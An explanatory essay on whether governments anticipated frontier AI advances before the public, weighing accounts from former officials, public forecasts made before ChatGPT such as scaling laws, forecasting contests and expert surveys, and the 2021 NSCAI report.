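# Whether governments anticipated frontier AI advances before the public did

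## What it would mean for a government to know first

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Private companies build almost all of them, and most people first encountered the technology in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. It is still unclear how much governments expected before then, and whether secret information gave them a head start. People who served in or advised those governments give accounts that are hard to reconcile.

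Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, is a prominent source for the view that the government saw AI advances coming. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a late 2025 interview, he said that he had arrived in government in 2021 with hypotheses about AI and computing power that he "couldn't prove to anyone", and that they had since come true. The New York Times titled its March 2025 interview with him *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*. Other people close to the same White House recall surprise. In *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, a June 2023 CNN report, Diamond quoted a member of a federal advisory committee on a "wake-up call" inside the government after ChatGPT. President Biden's science adviser recalled in Quartz that the president's first reaction to a set of AI demonstrations was "Wow, I can't believe it could do that."

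Both accounts can be true because a government is made up of many people. Buchanan himself describes a small group who cared about computing power while most of their colleagues were busy with COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine. A useful answer therefore specifies who knew what, on what date, and ahead of whom.

### The basic terms

A language model is a program that a developer trains on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Once trained, it can write, answer questions and produce code. Nobody writes out the rules it follows. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, data passes through layers of connected nodes, and when the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections to improve its performance. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes. The largest training runs of 2025 probably passed 10^26 operations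 (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Compute matters to foresight because of the scaling laws, measured regularities by which a model's prediction error falls as compute, data and model size grow. Anyone who knew of these laws could try to use them to predict the error of larger models.

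AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system able to do almost any cognitive task a person can do. Definitions vary. In its description of the Buchanan interview, the New York Times described AGI as beating humans at almost any such task, which is a higher bar. A forecast of AGI that doesn't define the term is hard to score.

In the United States, a security clearance is a federal agency's finding that someone is eligible to see classified information, meaning information the government holds secret by law. A clearance confers only eligibility, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023). To read a particular document, the holder must also need it for the job and have signed a nondisclosure agreement. Intelligence sources and especially sensitive programmes have further restrictions beyond the three ordinary levels (confidential, secret and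 top secret). The Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Rises to 5.1 Million* (2014) gives the number of people with clearances as 5.1 million. That figure is old, but it is so large that the great majority of those people can have had no work reason to see anything secret about AI. The President and members of Congress do not need a clearance.

### Ahead of whom?

A government can easily know about AI advances before the general public does. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked in the White House science office until the summer of 2022, told Diamond that ChatGPT spread concerns that people who had been paying attention already had but the general public did not. Anyone who followed the field was therefore ahead of the public, so a government that was ahead has shown only that some of its staff read the research.

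It is much harder for a government to know before informed outsiders do. These are people such as academics, forecasters and some journalists who follow the published research closely but have no clearance and don't work at an AI developer. They read the same papers as officials and may have more time to read them. Dean Ball, who spent four months of 2025 as an AI adviser in the Trump White House, warned in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan* that anyone taking such a post should arrive with their policy ideas already worked out, because there is no time to develop them inside. If that is typical, officials rely largely on the understanding of AI they had before they started. Buchanan's account is consistent with this. He traces his conviction to a published paper on scaling laws and to the language model GPT-3, both from 2020, and he had argued for the importance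 of computing power in *Foreign Affairs* that summer, before he entered the White House.

Staff of AI developers have company-private knowledge about their unreleased models. It is not classified, but outsiders cannot see it, even with a security clearance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. Stealth aircraft, by contrast, came out of a classified military programme, so the officials who ran it knew first. Buchanan called AI probably the first revolutionary technology since the railroad to come almost exclusively from the private sector, which would mean that companies have the earliest knowledge of it. After leaving the White House, Ball told a podcast host that he did not know "tremendously more" than the host did about the inside of the leading laboratories. Governments can close that gap through pre-release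 access, in which a government body tests a model before the public can use it.

Some officials have the clearance and duties to see relevant secrets, while others work from open sources. If both groups expected the same thing at the same time, classified knowledge doesn't explain what they expected. It becomes a plausible cause only if the cleared officials were ahead when everyone had access to the same public material.

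### Four things one can know early

"We knew AI was coming" can mean at least four things. The speaker may have known that a capability already existed because someone had built it and shown it to them. Or the speaker may have expected models to keep improving because they had improved as compute grew. The speaker may also be making the stronger claim that they knew when some advance would arrive. Or they may be claiming that they knew what the advance would do to jobs, war or schools.

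Secret information helps with some of these more than others. A single private demonstration can settle whether a capability exists. An outsider with the published measurements can project a trend nearly as well as an insider, who has perhaps one or two more recent data points. Secret information helps with timing only in the short term. Someone who knows that a company has finished training a model can make a good guess at the month of release, but is no better placed than others to date an advance five years away. No secret document contains the effects on society, so an official who saw a model months early could still be as wrong as anyone about them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which a model's results on pre-release tests don't reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the world. It also notes that economists still disagree about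 the size of the effect on jobs, more than three years after ChatGPT's release.

Defence planners have a similar list, written from the viewpoint of whoever is surprised. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a study for the US Army, repeats four types of surprise from a warning office in the Defense Intelligence Agency: a major breakthrough, the revelation of someone else's secret progress, progress that comes faster than expected, and a new use of existing resources. The German tank divisions of 1940 illustrate the new use. France knew about tanks but did not foresee what they could do when massed. Secret progress and unexpected speed match existence and timing fairly closely. The list leaves out the continuation of a known trend, presumably because planners do not count that as a surprise, yet this is the kind of foresight Buchanan mostly claims.

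### Four tests

A government anticipated an advance if its officials made a dated statement, or took a dated action, based on expecting that specific advance before anyone had shown it in public. Without a date, we can't tell whether the expectation came before the public demonstration. A memo from 2021 is more direct evidence of what officials expected that year than a 2025 interview, which shows what someone believes about 2021 four years later.

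The statement must also be specific enough that it could turn out to be false, such as "within two years a language model will write working programs from a plain request." "AI will transform national security" is too vague, because it would fit almost any course of events. Official writing tends to be vague in this way. Richards Heuer, a longtime CIA analyst, ran into this problem when he tried to check his colleagues' memories of their forecasts (CIA, 1999). The agency's estimates rarely stated probabilities in numbers, and often nobody could determine whether the event had occurred within the stated time.

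Bureaucracies produce warnings about everything, so a warning alone is weak evidence that a government believed a forecast. Acting on the forecast by spending money, quarrelling with a powerful company or damaging a trade relationship shows that somebody with authority took it seriously. But a government may take such a step for several reasons at once, and the step alone does not show which reasons were decisive.

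The last test is whether the same thing was already in print, and most claims of special foresight are likely to have trouble passing it. Intelligence services do not usually grade themselves this way. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, describes three methods they have used: whether the analysis met professional standards, whether it was accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision maker. Riehle finds none of them perfect. An assessment could pass all three and still contain nothing that a diligent reader of public research didn't already know. Such an assessment would be creditable, but it would show only that the government knew as much as informed outsiders.

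One accurate warning also proves little unless we know how many other warnings there were. The essay *Hindsight bias* argues that officials who had minor warnings of an al-Qaeda plot before the attacks of September 11, 2001 probably also had minor warnings about the mafia and about nuclear material for sale. For nearly any event, someone in a large government has probably written a paper predicting it. An accurate prediction is stronger evidence if the people in charge had picked it out beforehand.

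### Why memories are weak evidence

Hindsight bias is the belief that an event was more predictable than it seemed before it happened. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) reviews a literature of more than 800 papers and distinguishes three levels of the bias: misremembering one's own forecast ("I said it would happen"), believing the event was inevitable ("it had to happen"), and believing one foresaw it ("I knew it would happen"). A former official can show all three and still be sincere.

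The effect is large. The CIA chapter describes an experiment in which 119 people gave probabilities for possible outcomes of President Nixon's trips to Peking and Moscow in 1972. When asked three to six months later to recall their numbers, 84 percent remembered having been more confident than they were about events they believed had happened. In another experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave groups of readers a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. Readers who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at 33.8 percent, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2 percent. Across six such experiments, knowing an outcome roughly doubled its apparent probability. AHRQ PSNet's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2005) quotes Fischhoff's term for this drift, "creeping determinism". With a similar doubling, an adviser who in 2021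 saw a one-in-three chance of powerful AI within five years might now sincerely remember having thought it likely.

Warning people about the bias did not eliminate it in these experiments. The subjects were students, but Heuer expected the bias to be stronger in foreign affairs professionals, whose careers depend on a reputation for judgment. It is unclear whether expertise reduces the bias. Roese and Vohs report that an early pooled analysis found less bias among experts, but a later one, with more studies and a tighter definition of expertise, found no relation.

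Concern for reputation can also lead officials to exaggerate their surprise. People who feel responsible for a bad outcome tend to say that nobody could have seen it coming, while bystanders tend to claim that they knew. If critics blame an official for being unprepared, the official's claims of surprise therefore deserve some of the same skepticism as claims of foresight. Former officials may also want to influence current policy. According to Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, Buchanan has been trying to persuade journalists and policymakers to take the prospect of transformative AI more seriously. He may be entirely right about that, but his account of the past is also part of his effort to persuade them.

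Hindsight also makes outsiders look more prescient than they were, which is easier to miss. The 2020 papers that people cite today are the ones that turned out right, and their significance is more obvious now than it was when they were among all the others. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter, whom Heuer quotes, wrote that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear". Heuer suggests imagining the opposite outcome. If a memo or blog post would now look like hype had language models stalled in 2021, its author made a good bet, which is worth something but falls short of knowledge.

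### Why silence proves little

The law requires officials to keep quiet about anything secret they know about AI, and officials who know nothing have nothing to announce. Silence is about equally likely in both cases, so it should barely change one's estimate of whether officials know something.

Governments have sometimes kept major successes secret for decades. British codebreakers used a machine called the Bombe to help break the German Enigma cipher during the Second World War, and Britain did not declassify the machine's existence until the mid-1970s, according to the National Academies. Anyone who concluded in 1960 that the codebreakers had failed, because Britain had never announced a success, would have been wrong.

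Present-day government secrecy about AI could mean that officials have much to conceal or very little to show. In August 2026 the Trump administration declined to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models before release. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the process for deciding which models fall under the framework may itself be classified. Ball, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, worried that officials might one day test models the public does not know exist against standards nobody may disclose. A Semafor columnist concluded from the same secrecy that "there isn't a ball to hide yet". In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the small federal office that assesses new models had stopped publishing its research.

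In the 2025 interview where he played down his knowledge of the laboratories, Ball declined to list the technologies he thought might upset the field, saying that some of what he had seen should not be public. He apparently did hold secrets about those technologies, though not about the laboratories, where listeners might most have expected them.

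## What informed outsiders had on record before ChatGPT

By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, anyone could go online and read almost three years of research on what happens when language models get bigger. A smaller number of people had published forecasts with dates and numbers, which we can now check against what happened. This record is the standard for judging officials' claims that they saw these advances coming.

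### A formula for improvement

The central paper came out in January 2020. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained a large set of models that ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. (Parameters are the connection strengths that training adjusts.) They then measured each model's loss, a number that is low when the model gives a high probability to the piece of text that actually comes next. The loss fell along a smooth curve as the models, the data and the training compute grew. For compute, the curve is:

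L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05, or more simply, L ∝ C^(−0.05)

L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant with no deep meaning, since it depends on details such as how the researchers split text into pieces. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a drop of about 11 percent. With the paper's constant, a model trained on about 9 × 10^18 operations has a loss of roughly 2.98, and ten times as many operations reduce it to 2.66. This means the typical probability that the model assigns to the correct next piece of text rises from about 5 to 7 percent.

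That is a modest return on a tenfold increase in compute, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. The result was important because it was so regular. The formula held over a hundred-million-fold increase in compute, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curve bending at the top of their range, though they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero. They also found that a model's internal layout mattered very little compared with its size. A company could therefore buy progress with chips and electricity, without waiting for a new idea. Kaplan and colleagues made the forecast explicit, writing, "We expect that larger language models will perform better".

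The formula is a curve fitted to measurements, and nobody has derived it from first principles. The textbook treatment in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it a local empirical model, with slopes that can differ between experimental settings, and adds a floor below which the loss cannot go. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any extra compute for larger models and relatively little for more data. A little over two years later, in a 2022 paper that outsiders could also read, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a new formula and revised the split between model size and data for a fixed amount of compute, as *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) recounts.

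The larger limitation is that loss is an average over all kinds of text. A fall of 11 percent might come from slightly better grammar everywhere or from a new ability to do algebra, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them. Someone who trusted the formula completely in 2020 could have estimated the loss of a model a thousand times larger without knowing whether that model could write a working program or pass a law exam. Over the next three years, outsiders disagreed mostly about which skills a model with a given loss would have.

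### From GPT-3 to Minerva

Within months, OpenAI tested the trend on a much larger scale. In May 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* introduced GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained all eight on 300 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models read. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), training the largest model took about 3 × 10^23 operations. That model had more than a hundred times as many parameters as its predecessor, GPT-2, and its loss was close to the value predicted from the earlier curve.

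GPT-3 could also learn a task from a few examples typed into the prompt, an ability nobody had predicted from the curve. It would often carry on with the task correctly without any further training. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a public survey of the field, called this "surprising behavior" and noted that it was mostly absent in GPT-2. Average accuracy across 42 tests rose with model size, and it rose fastest when the model was given examples. GPT-3 beat specially trained systems on some tasks and lost to them on others. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (February 2021), a workshop report, recorded that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from scaling up the model and its data. Several of them expected the trend to continue in models much larger than GPT-3. A US government commission also cited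 GPT-3 in its 2021 report, and some of the officials behind the later chip export controls had read the same papers.

In July 2021 OpenAI described Codex, a version of GPT-3 that it had trained further on publicly available code. Codex solved 28.8 percent of a set of short programming problems on the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. GitHub had already begun offering working programmers a preview of Copilot, an assistant built on Codex.

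In early 2022 OpenAI published InstructGPT, which addressed another weakness of GPT-3: it continued text, so it might respond to a question with another question. OpenAI had people write example answers and rank the model's attempts, then trained the model towards the answers they preferred. Testers preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A model could evidently become far more useful to ordinary people with very little extra compute, which someone following only the scaling curve would have missed. OpenAI applied the same method to conversation to produce ChatGPT.

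Google's PaLM followed in April 2022 with 540 billion parameters. On some tasks its scores jumped abruptly between the middle-sized model and the largest, although the loss had fallen smoothly. Researchers were also finding ways to get more out of existing models. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), since updated, describes 2022 results showing that models reason better when the prompt contains worked examples with intermediate steps, and that even adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer helps. At the end of June, Google combined these advances in Minerva. It trained PaLM further on mathematical and scientific text, had it write out its working, and took the most common answer from many attempts. Minerva's score on a set of competition mathematics problems astonished people who had spent the previous year trying to forecast it.

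### A forecasting contest on four tests

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had set up the contest in August 2021. He hired the forecasting platform Hypermind, whose participants earn money for accurate probabilities, and asked them to predict the best published score on four benchmarks, or standard tests, on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks tested language models: MATH, a set of competition problems with free-form answers, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from high school to postgraduate level. The other two tested how well computer vision models recognise actions in video and classify images altered to fool them.

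Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, published the first results that summer.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Both language results fell outside the range the forecasters had given a 90 percent probability. The MMLU score came from Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their new recipe, and the MATH score came from Minerva. The best MATH score in 2021 had been 6.9 percent, and the forecasters had not expected about 52 percent until 2025, so the field made nearly four years of expected progress in one.

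The scoring depended partly on luck, because Google released the Minerva result on the day the forecasts fell due. A day earlier, the record was still about 7 percent, and the same forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic for 2022. But within 24 hours their forecasts for later years would have looked badly wrong, so the timing affects the size of the 2022 miss more than it affects how to judge their view of progress.

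The forecasters may have done poorly partly because the average payout was only about $80 per benchmark and Hypermind's interface limited how much uncertainty they could express. Steinhardt had a partial check on this, because he had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, for a forecast of MATH scores in 2026 with no limits on the shape of the answer. Minerva's 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who had published his own numbers, commented on Steinhardt's post that the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even with a better interface.

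Specialists' intuitions were no better. Steinhardt had said that the forecast of more than 50 percent by 2025 changed his view considerably, because he expected MATH to stay hard. He and the other researchers who built the test had found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and concluded that scale alone would not be enough. They were right in a narrow sense, since Minerva also needed specialised data and better ways of using the model, but they underestimated how soon someone would combine these with scale. One reader later pointed out that hardly anyone had tried the test by 2021, which was a reason to allow for a large jump.

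Outsiders learned quickly from the miss. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023 and explained his reasoning. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the best MATH score a year later was 69.6 percent, close to the middle of his range, and that the MMLU result was also well inside his range. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did slightly better than he did. These forecasts were made four months before ChatGPT was released and covered the period in which OpenAI released its successor, GPT-4. At least some outsiders therefore had a well-calibrated public estimate of how well the next generation would do on two demanding tests.

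Other forecasters still lagged, and being even a few weeks behind on AI research could make a forecast much less accurate. In the first stage of a large 2022 forecasting tournament, generalist "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on other subjects, gave only a 5 percent chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55 percent in 2024. Minerva had reached 50 percent at about the time they answered. The AI specialists did better, though Steinhardt thought this might be because they had heard of Minerva in time.

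### What the researchers expected

Questions about general AI drew a wider range of answers. Between 12 June and 3 August 2022, the research group AI Impacts emailed about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences and received 738 replies, a response rate of 17 percent. It asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reported a combined forecast of a 50 percent chance by 2059. A similar survey in 2016 had given 2061, so the forecast moved two years earlier over a six-year period that included GPT-3, Codex and PaLM.

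The forecast moved much further the following year. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) repeated the survey with 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 and got 2047. This was 13 years earlier than the 2022 answer, which had been recalculated from 2059 to 2060. Many of the relevant papers had already been available to the 2022 respondents, but ChatGPT, GPT-4 and other prominent products came out between the surveys. This suggests that many researchers had not been projecting the published trends and changed their forecasts after seeing the technology work.

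We shouldn't rely too heavily on any of these dates. When the researchers asked in 2022 about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the answer was 2164, more than a century later, though the two events are nearly the same. In the 2023 survey, people asked to name a year for a given probability put the even chance 17 years away, while those asked to name a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues caution that AI researchers are experts in AI and may have no particular skill at forecasting. An early date doesn't prove insight either. In an older survey, reported in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the American public gave an even chance of such machines by 2026, decades earlier than the experts' date, and respondents with computer science or engineering degrees gave somewhat later dates than the rest.

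The survey's questions about particular tasks are more revealing because some of the forecasts could soon be checked. The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, had judges decide which of 32 milestones AI had reached. They ruled that ChatGPT, released about four months after the survey closed, met five more, including giving good answers to questions with no definite correct answer. The researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years. They also expected AI to write simple sorting programs in Python by 2025, although Codex had done so in 2021, and to win at top-level poker by 2027, although a program had beaten champions in 2019.

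The 2016 survey, however, had looked excellent on many of the same questions, with as many milestones arriving earlier than forecast as later. Alexander suspects that people who have never thought hard about a question give a timeframe that sounds reasonable, such as six years for something difficult, no matter when they are asked. That habit happened to produce good dates in 2016, but by 2022 it produced dates that were far too late. If Alexander is right, the earlier success was partly luck, and researchers who published at leading conferences had not necessarily followed the evidence on language models.

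Metaculus let anyone submit forecasts and gave more weight to people with better records. It had two popular questions on general AI. The easier one required a system that could pass a college entrance exam, interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The harder one required a system that could answer questions on any subject at an expert level, succeed in programming interviews and assemble a Lego set. Both also required the system to pass for human in conversation. These standards are lower than doing every human task, so the forecast dates are not comparable with the survey's. In the spring of 2022, as PaLM and other large models appeared, the forecast for the easier question moved more than a decade closer.

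Metaculus forecasters responded to research months before ChatGPT, while the surveyed researchers as a group did not. But the forecasters too were generally slow to anticipate progress. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that participants in a Metaculus tournament with prize money had underestimated progress on benchmarks. After Minerva, the site's forecast for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad moved from about ten years away to about seven. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores three years later, in July 2025.

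### Two people who took the trend seriously

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen published the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020, soon after the GPT-3 paper. Gwern argued that the gains from size had continued past the point where most researchers expected them to stop, and that simple networks might acquire increasingly general abilities if developers kept making them larger. Few organisations outside OpenAI seemed willing to bet on this, and Gwern criticised the complacency of those who dismissed the idea. The essay was strong on the direction of progress but weaker on timing, and it made few predictions that could be scored year by year.

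Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, took a greater risk of being wrong by writing an imagined history of the next five years. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), published on 6 August 2021, goes one year at a time, and he treated each year as settled before imagining the next. In his scenario for 2022, companies have adapted large models into fun but erratic chatbots, and excitement is building. In 2023 "the hype is insane" and revenue covers training costs. By 2024 the United States and China are openly fighting over chips, with export controls. In 2025 developers care less about size and more about letting models run for longer before they answer, and in 2026 AI assistants finally work for serious economic tasks.

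Much of that happened, some of it sooner than predicted. The export controls came in October 2022. AI mastered the board game Diplomacy in late 2022, which Kokotajlo had expected in 2025. *What 2026 looks like* also describes AI persuasion dividing the internet into separate ideological territories, which did not happen. Kokotajlo conceded that he had basically been wrong about propaganda in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He also expected new chip factories to relieve the shortage by 2024, but they ran late. He wrote that the largest training run would level off at around 5 × 10^25 operations in 2024, but developers probably passed that figure the following year.

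Kokotajlo told Collier that he had reasoned from existing technology to the obvious next step, and that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. His sources were public, including published projections of how fast developers were scaling up, so his essay is the most demanding comparison for any official who claims to have foreseen this period. But it was one of a great many essays, and people remember it because it came out well. A reader in 2021 had no reliable way to know it was the one to believe, and Kokotajlo himself had warned that he fully expected the world to diverge from it quickly.

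### How forecasters have scored since

Forecasters kept underestimating AI progress for years after ChatGPT's release. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts came closer but still expected it to be slower than it was. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The score was 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. In December 2024, more than a thousand researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one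 in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Leaders of AI companies were the main exception in a period when nearly everyone else was too pessimistic about AI progress. Todd found them slightly too optimistic, and reckons that a listener who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. They had seen unreleased models, which may explain part of their advantage. But they were also selling the product, which gave them a reason to be optimistic, and optimism was the right bias to have at the time.

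Some shorter-term forecasts were good. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40 percent for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and the actual result was 40.7 percent. Forecasters were also fairly close on a software engineering test and a computer use test, but 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test. As with Steinhardt's forecasts in 2022, people who had a recent result to work from could forecast a year ahead fairly well. Errors were larger over longer periods and on kinds of problems that AI had barely begun to solve.

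### The view in November 2022

A careful reader in November 2022 had good grounds to expect that a model larger than PaLM or GPT-3 would predict text better, and could estimate roughly how much better. The reader could also expect it to do well on exams and competition mathematics, because calibrated forecasts for both were already public. AI programming assistants were already on sale. The reader could reasonably have guessed that a chatbot would become popular, since OpenAI had published its method for making models follow instructions and Kokotajlo had described such a product 15 months earlier.

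A reader of the published research could not have known that ChatGPT would be released on 30 November 2022, or that it would reach so many people so quickly. Its abilities were only a modest step beyond those of models that developers could already pay OpenAI to use. Informed outsiders were surprised largely by the public's response, which scaling laws do not predict. The research also gave little guidance on which skills would appear next, in what order, or how they would affect schools and jobs.

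OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 that summer, but this was not public. In a comment under *AI forecasting two years in*, a participant in both Hypermind's contest and the 2022 tournament wrote that he had stayed out of the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score "many months before the public". Any official who knew that score in November 2022 would have been ahead of every outsider who relied on published research, but could have learned it only from OpenAI or from someone OpenAI had told.

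## The 2021 report of the US National Security Commission on AI

In 2018 the US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body to advise it and the President on AI and national security. The commission began work the following spring. Its members unanimously approved a final report on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). This was nine months after the release of GPT-3 and 21 months before the release of ChatGPT. The report therefore records what a well-connected official body expected at that time, and footnotes in a January 2021 draft show where many of those expectations came from.

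The commission could only advise, and it spent much of its report criticizing the rest of the government for being unprepared. An accurate forecast in the report would show that some official advisers anticipated an advance, but not that anyone in power believed them.

### Members and access

Congress appointed twelve of the commission's fifteen members, the defence secretary two and the commerce secretary one, as HSToday reported. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, with Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, as vice chair. Several members held senior jobs in the industry. Eric Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Andy Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Safra Catz ran Oracle, and Andrew Moore led AI at Google's cloud division. Others had ties to the intelligence agencies. Jason Matheny, who joined the White House staff later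 in 2021, had directed IARPA, which funds research for the agencies. Chris Darby headed In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that the agencies pay to find useful start-ups. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* also lists a NASA scientist and a university president among the members.

The commission saw classified material. Its executive director, Bajraktari, recalled "countless briefings—classified and unclassified" in *Letter from the Executive Director*. Departments lent it civilian and military staff, and it consulted hundreds of people in companies, universities and government. Schmidt told the House Science Committee that the White House and the intelligence agencies had given the commission their time and answered its questions.

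It is unclear whether the commission also wrote a classified annex. The contents page of NSCAI's *The Final Report* lists a glossary, draft legislation, a funding table and biographies, but no annex. NSCAI's *Preface* doesn't mention one either, though it excludes classified material from the commission's promise of transparency, so an annex could exist without being mentioned. Any annex would more likely concern foreign weapons and American agencies' own systems than language models, since private companies were building the leading ones.

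The members' published statements are better evidence. If they had secret evidence of an approaching breakthrough, they would have had to keep quiet about it, but they would not have had to write that such breakthroughs were decades away, as they did in the January draft.

Any advantage the commission had over the public more likely came from companies' private knowledge. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and licensed GPT-3 in 2020. Google announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, less than three months after the commission reported. Horvitz worked at Microsoft and Moore at Google, but what they had seen and what they told the other commissioners is not publicly known. Everything in the commission's overview of language models was available in OpenAI's published paper or the press.

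The members' jobs also created conflicts of interest. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report on how to maintain U.S. dominance* noted that Horvitz and Moore abstained on two chapters, one on the foundations of future defence and one on federal support for AI innovation. The report called for shared access to cloud computing, which Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle sell.

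### The passages on language models

The commission noticed GPT-3 quickly. In the October 2020 interim report, the commission's leaders described AI progress as a "step function", meaning a sudden jump, and pointed to a program that wrote human-like prose. They wrote that the AI revolution had "shaken the strategic terrain beneath our feet" within a few months.

By January the commissioners were calmer, writing in NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), "We are fortunate. The AI revolution is not a strategic surprise." They argued that Americans already lived with AI and could watch research turn into applications before facing its full effects on national security. The commission could therefore warn the country in advance, instead of explaining afterwards why people had ignored earlier warnings. This argument did not depend on secret intelligence. The commissioners thought the country had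 time because research and its applications were publicly visible, so an attentive outsider would have had just as much time.

The passage about language is more specific, but it describes advances that had already happened. The commissioners wrote that five years earlier "few would have predicted" the recent breakthroughs, which had produced systems whose writing was "almost indistinguishable from human prose". They cited the GPT-3 paper. A table in the same chapter lists answering questions, writing text and "generating code from verbal descriptions" as things AI could already do, citing the GPT-3 paper again, OpenAI's website and a Business Insider story about a developer whose app built websites from plain descriptions. The commission deserves some credit for including code, since OpenAI did not publish Codex for another six months, but its evidence was public.

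The March version of the chapter, NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, keeps the sentence and its footnote unchanged, along with the forecast that follows, that there was "no AI slowdown in sight". The commission was right, but its evidence was thin. It cited rising investment in AI companies and a UNESCO figure of almost $1.7 trillion for worldwide spending on research of every kind. The scaling laws would have supported the forecast much better, but the commission does not cite them in the footnotes to this passage.

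The commission revised other parts of the text between January and March. The draft introduction compares AI to electricity in Thomas Edison's day and says the country is at "a similar juncture", while the final executive summary says AI is "not even comparable" to electricity but keeps Edison's words about a "field of fields". The draft describes China as already an AI peer "in some areas of research and applications", and Schmidt and Work call it a peer "in many areas" in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*. These changes make the report sound more urgent but do not affect what the commission expected of language models.

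### "Decades away"

The draft's passage on general AI looks least accurate in hindsight. The commissioners wrote that AI had so far shown "narrow and deep competencies", whereas people learn without explicit instruction, carry skills from one task to another and reason with a great deal of common sense. They noted a debate about whether general AI would need particular breakthroughs or would come from steadily broadening the abilities of existing systems. They thought either route would require significant progress in several research areas, including reasoning and learning from less data. They described breakthroughs as "decades away and in no way guaranteed", but said the United States should still work towards them.

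The March version keeps this passage's heading and opening sentence. The words "decades away" come from the January draft, so it is fairest to judge them as the commission's view in January.

The draft gives no source for the estimate. The nearest footnote, attached to a remark that some organisations were pursuing general AI, cites two web articles that list companies in the field, one of them titled "9 Companies Doing Exceptional Work In AGI, Just Like OpenAI". If the commission had better information about the race to build general AI, it didn't use it here.

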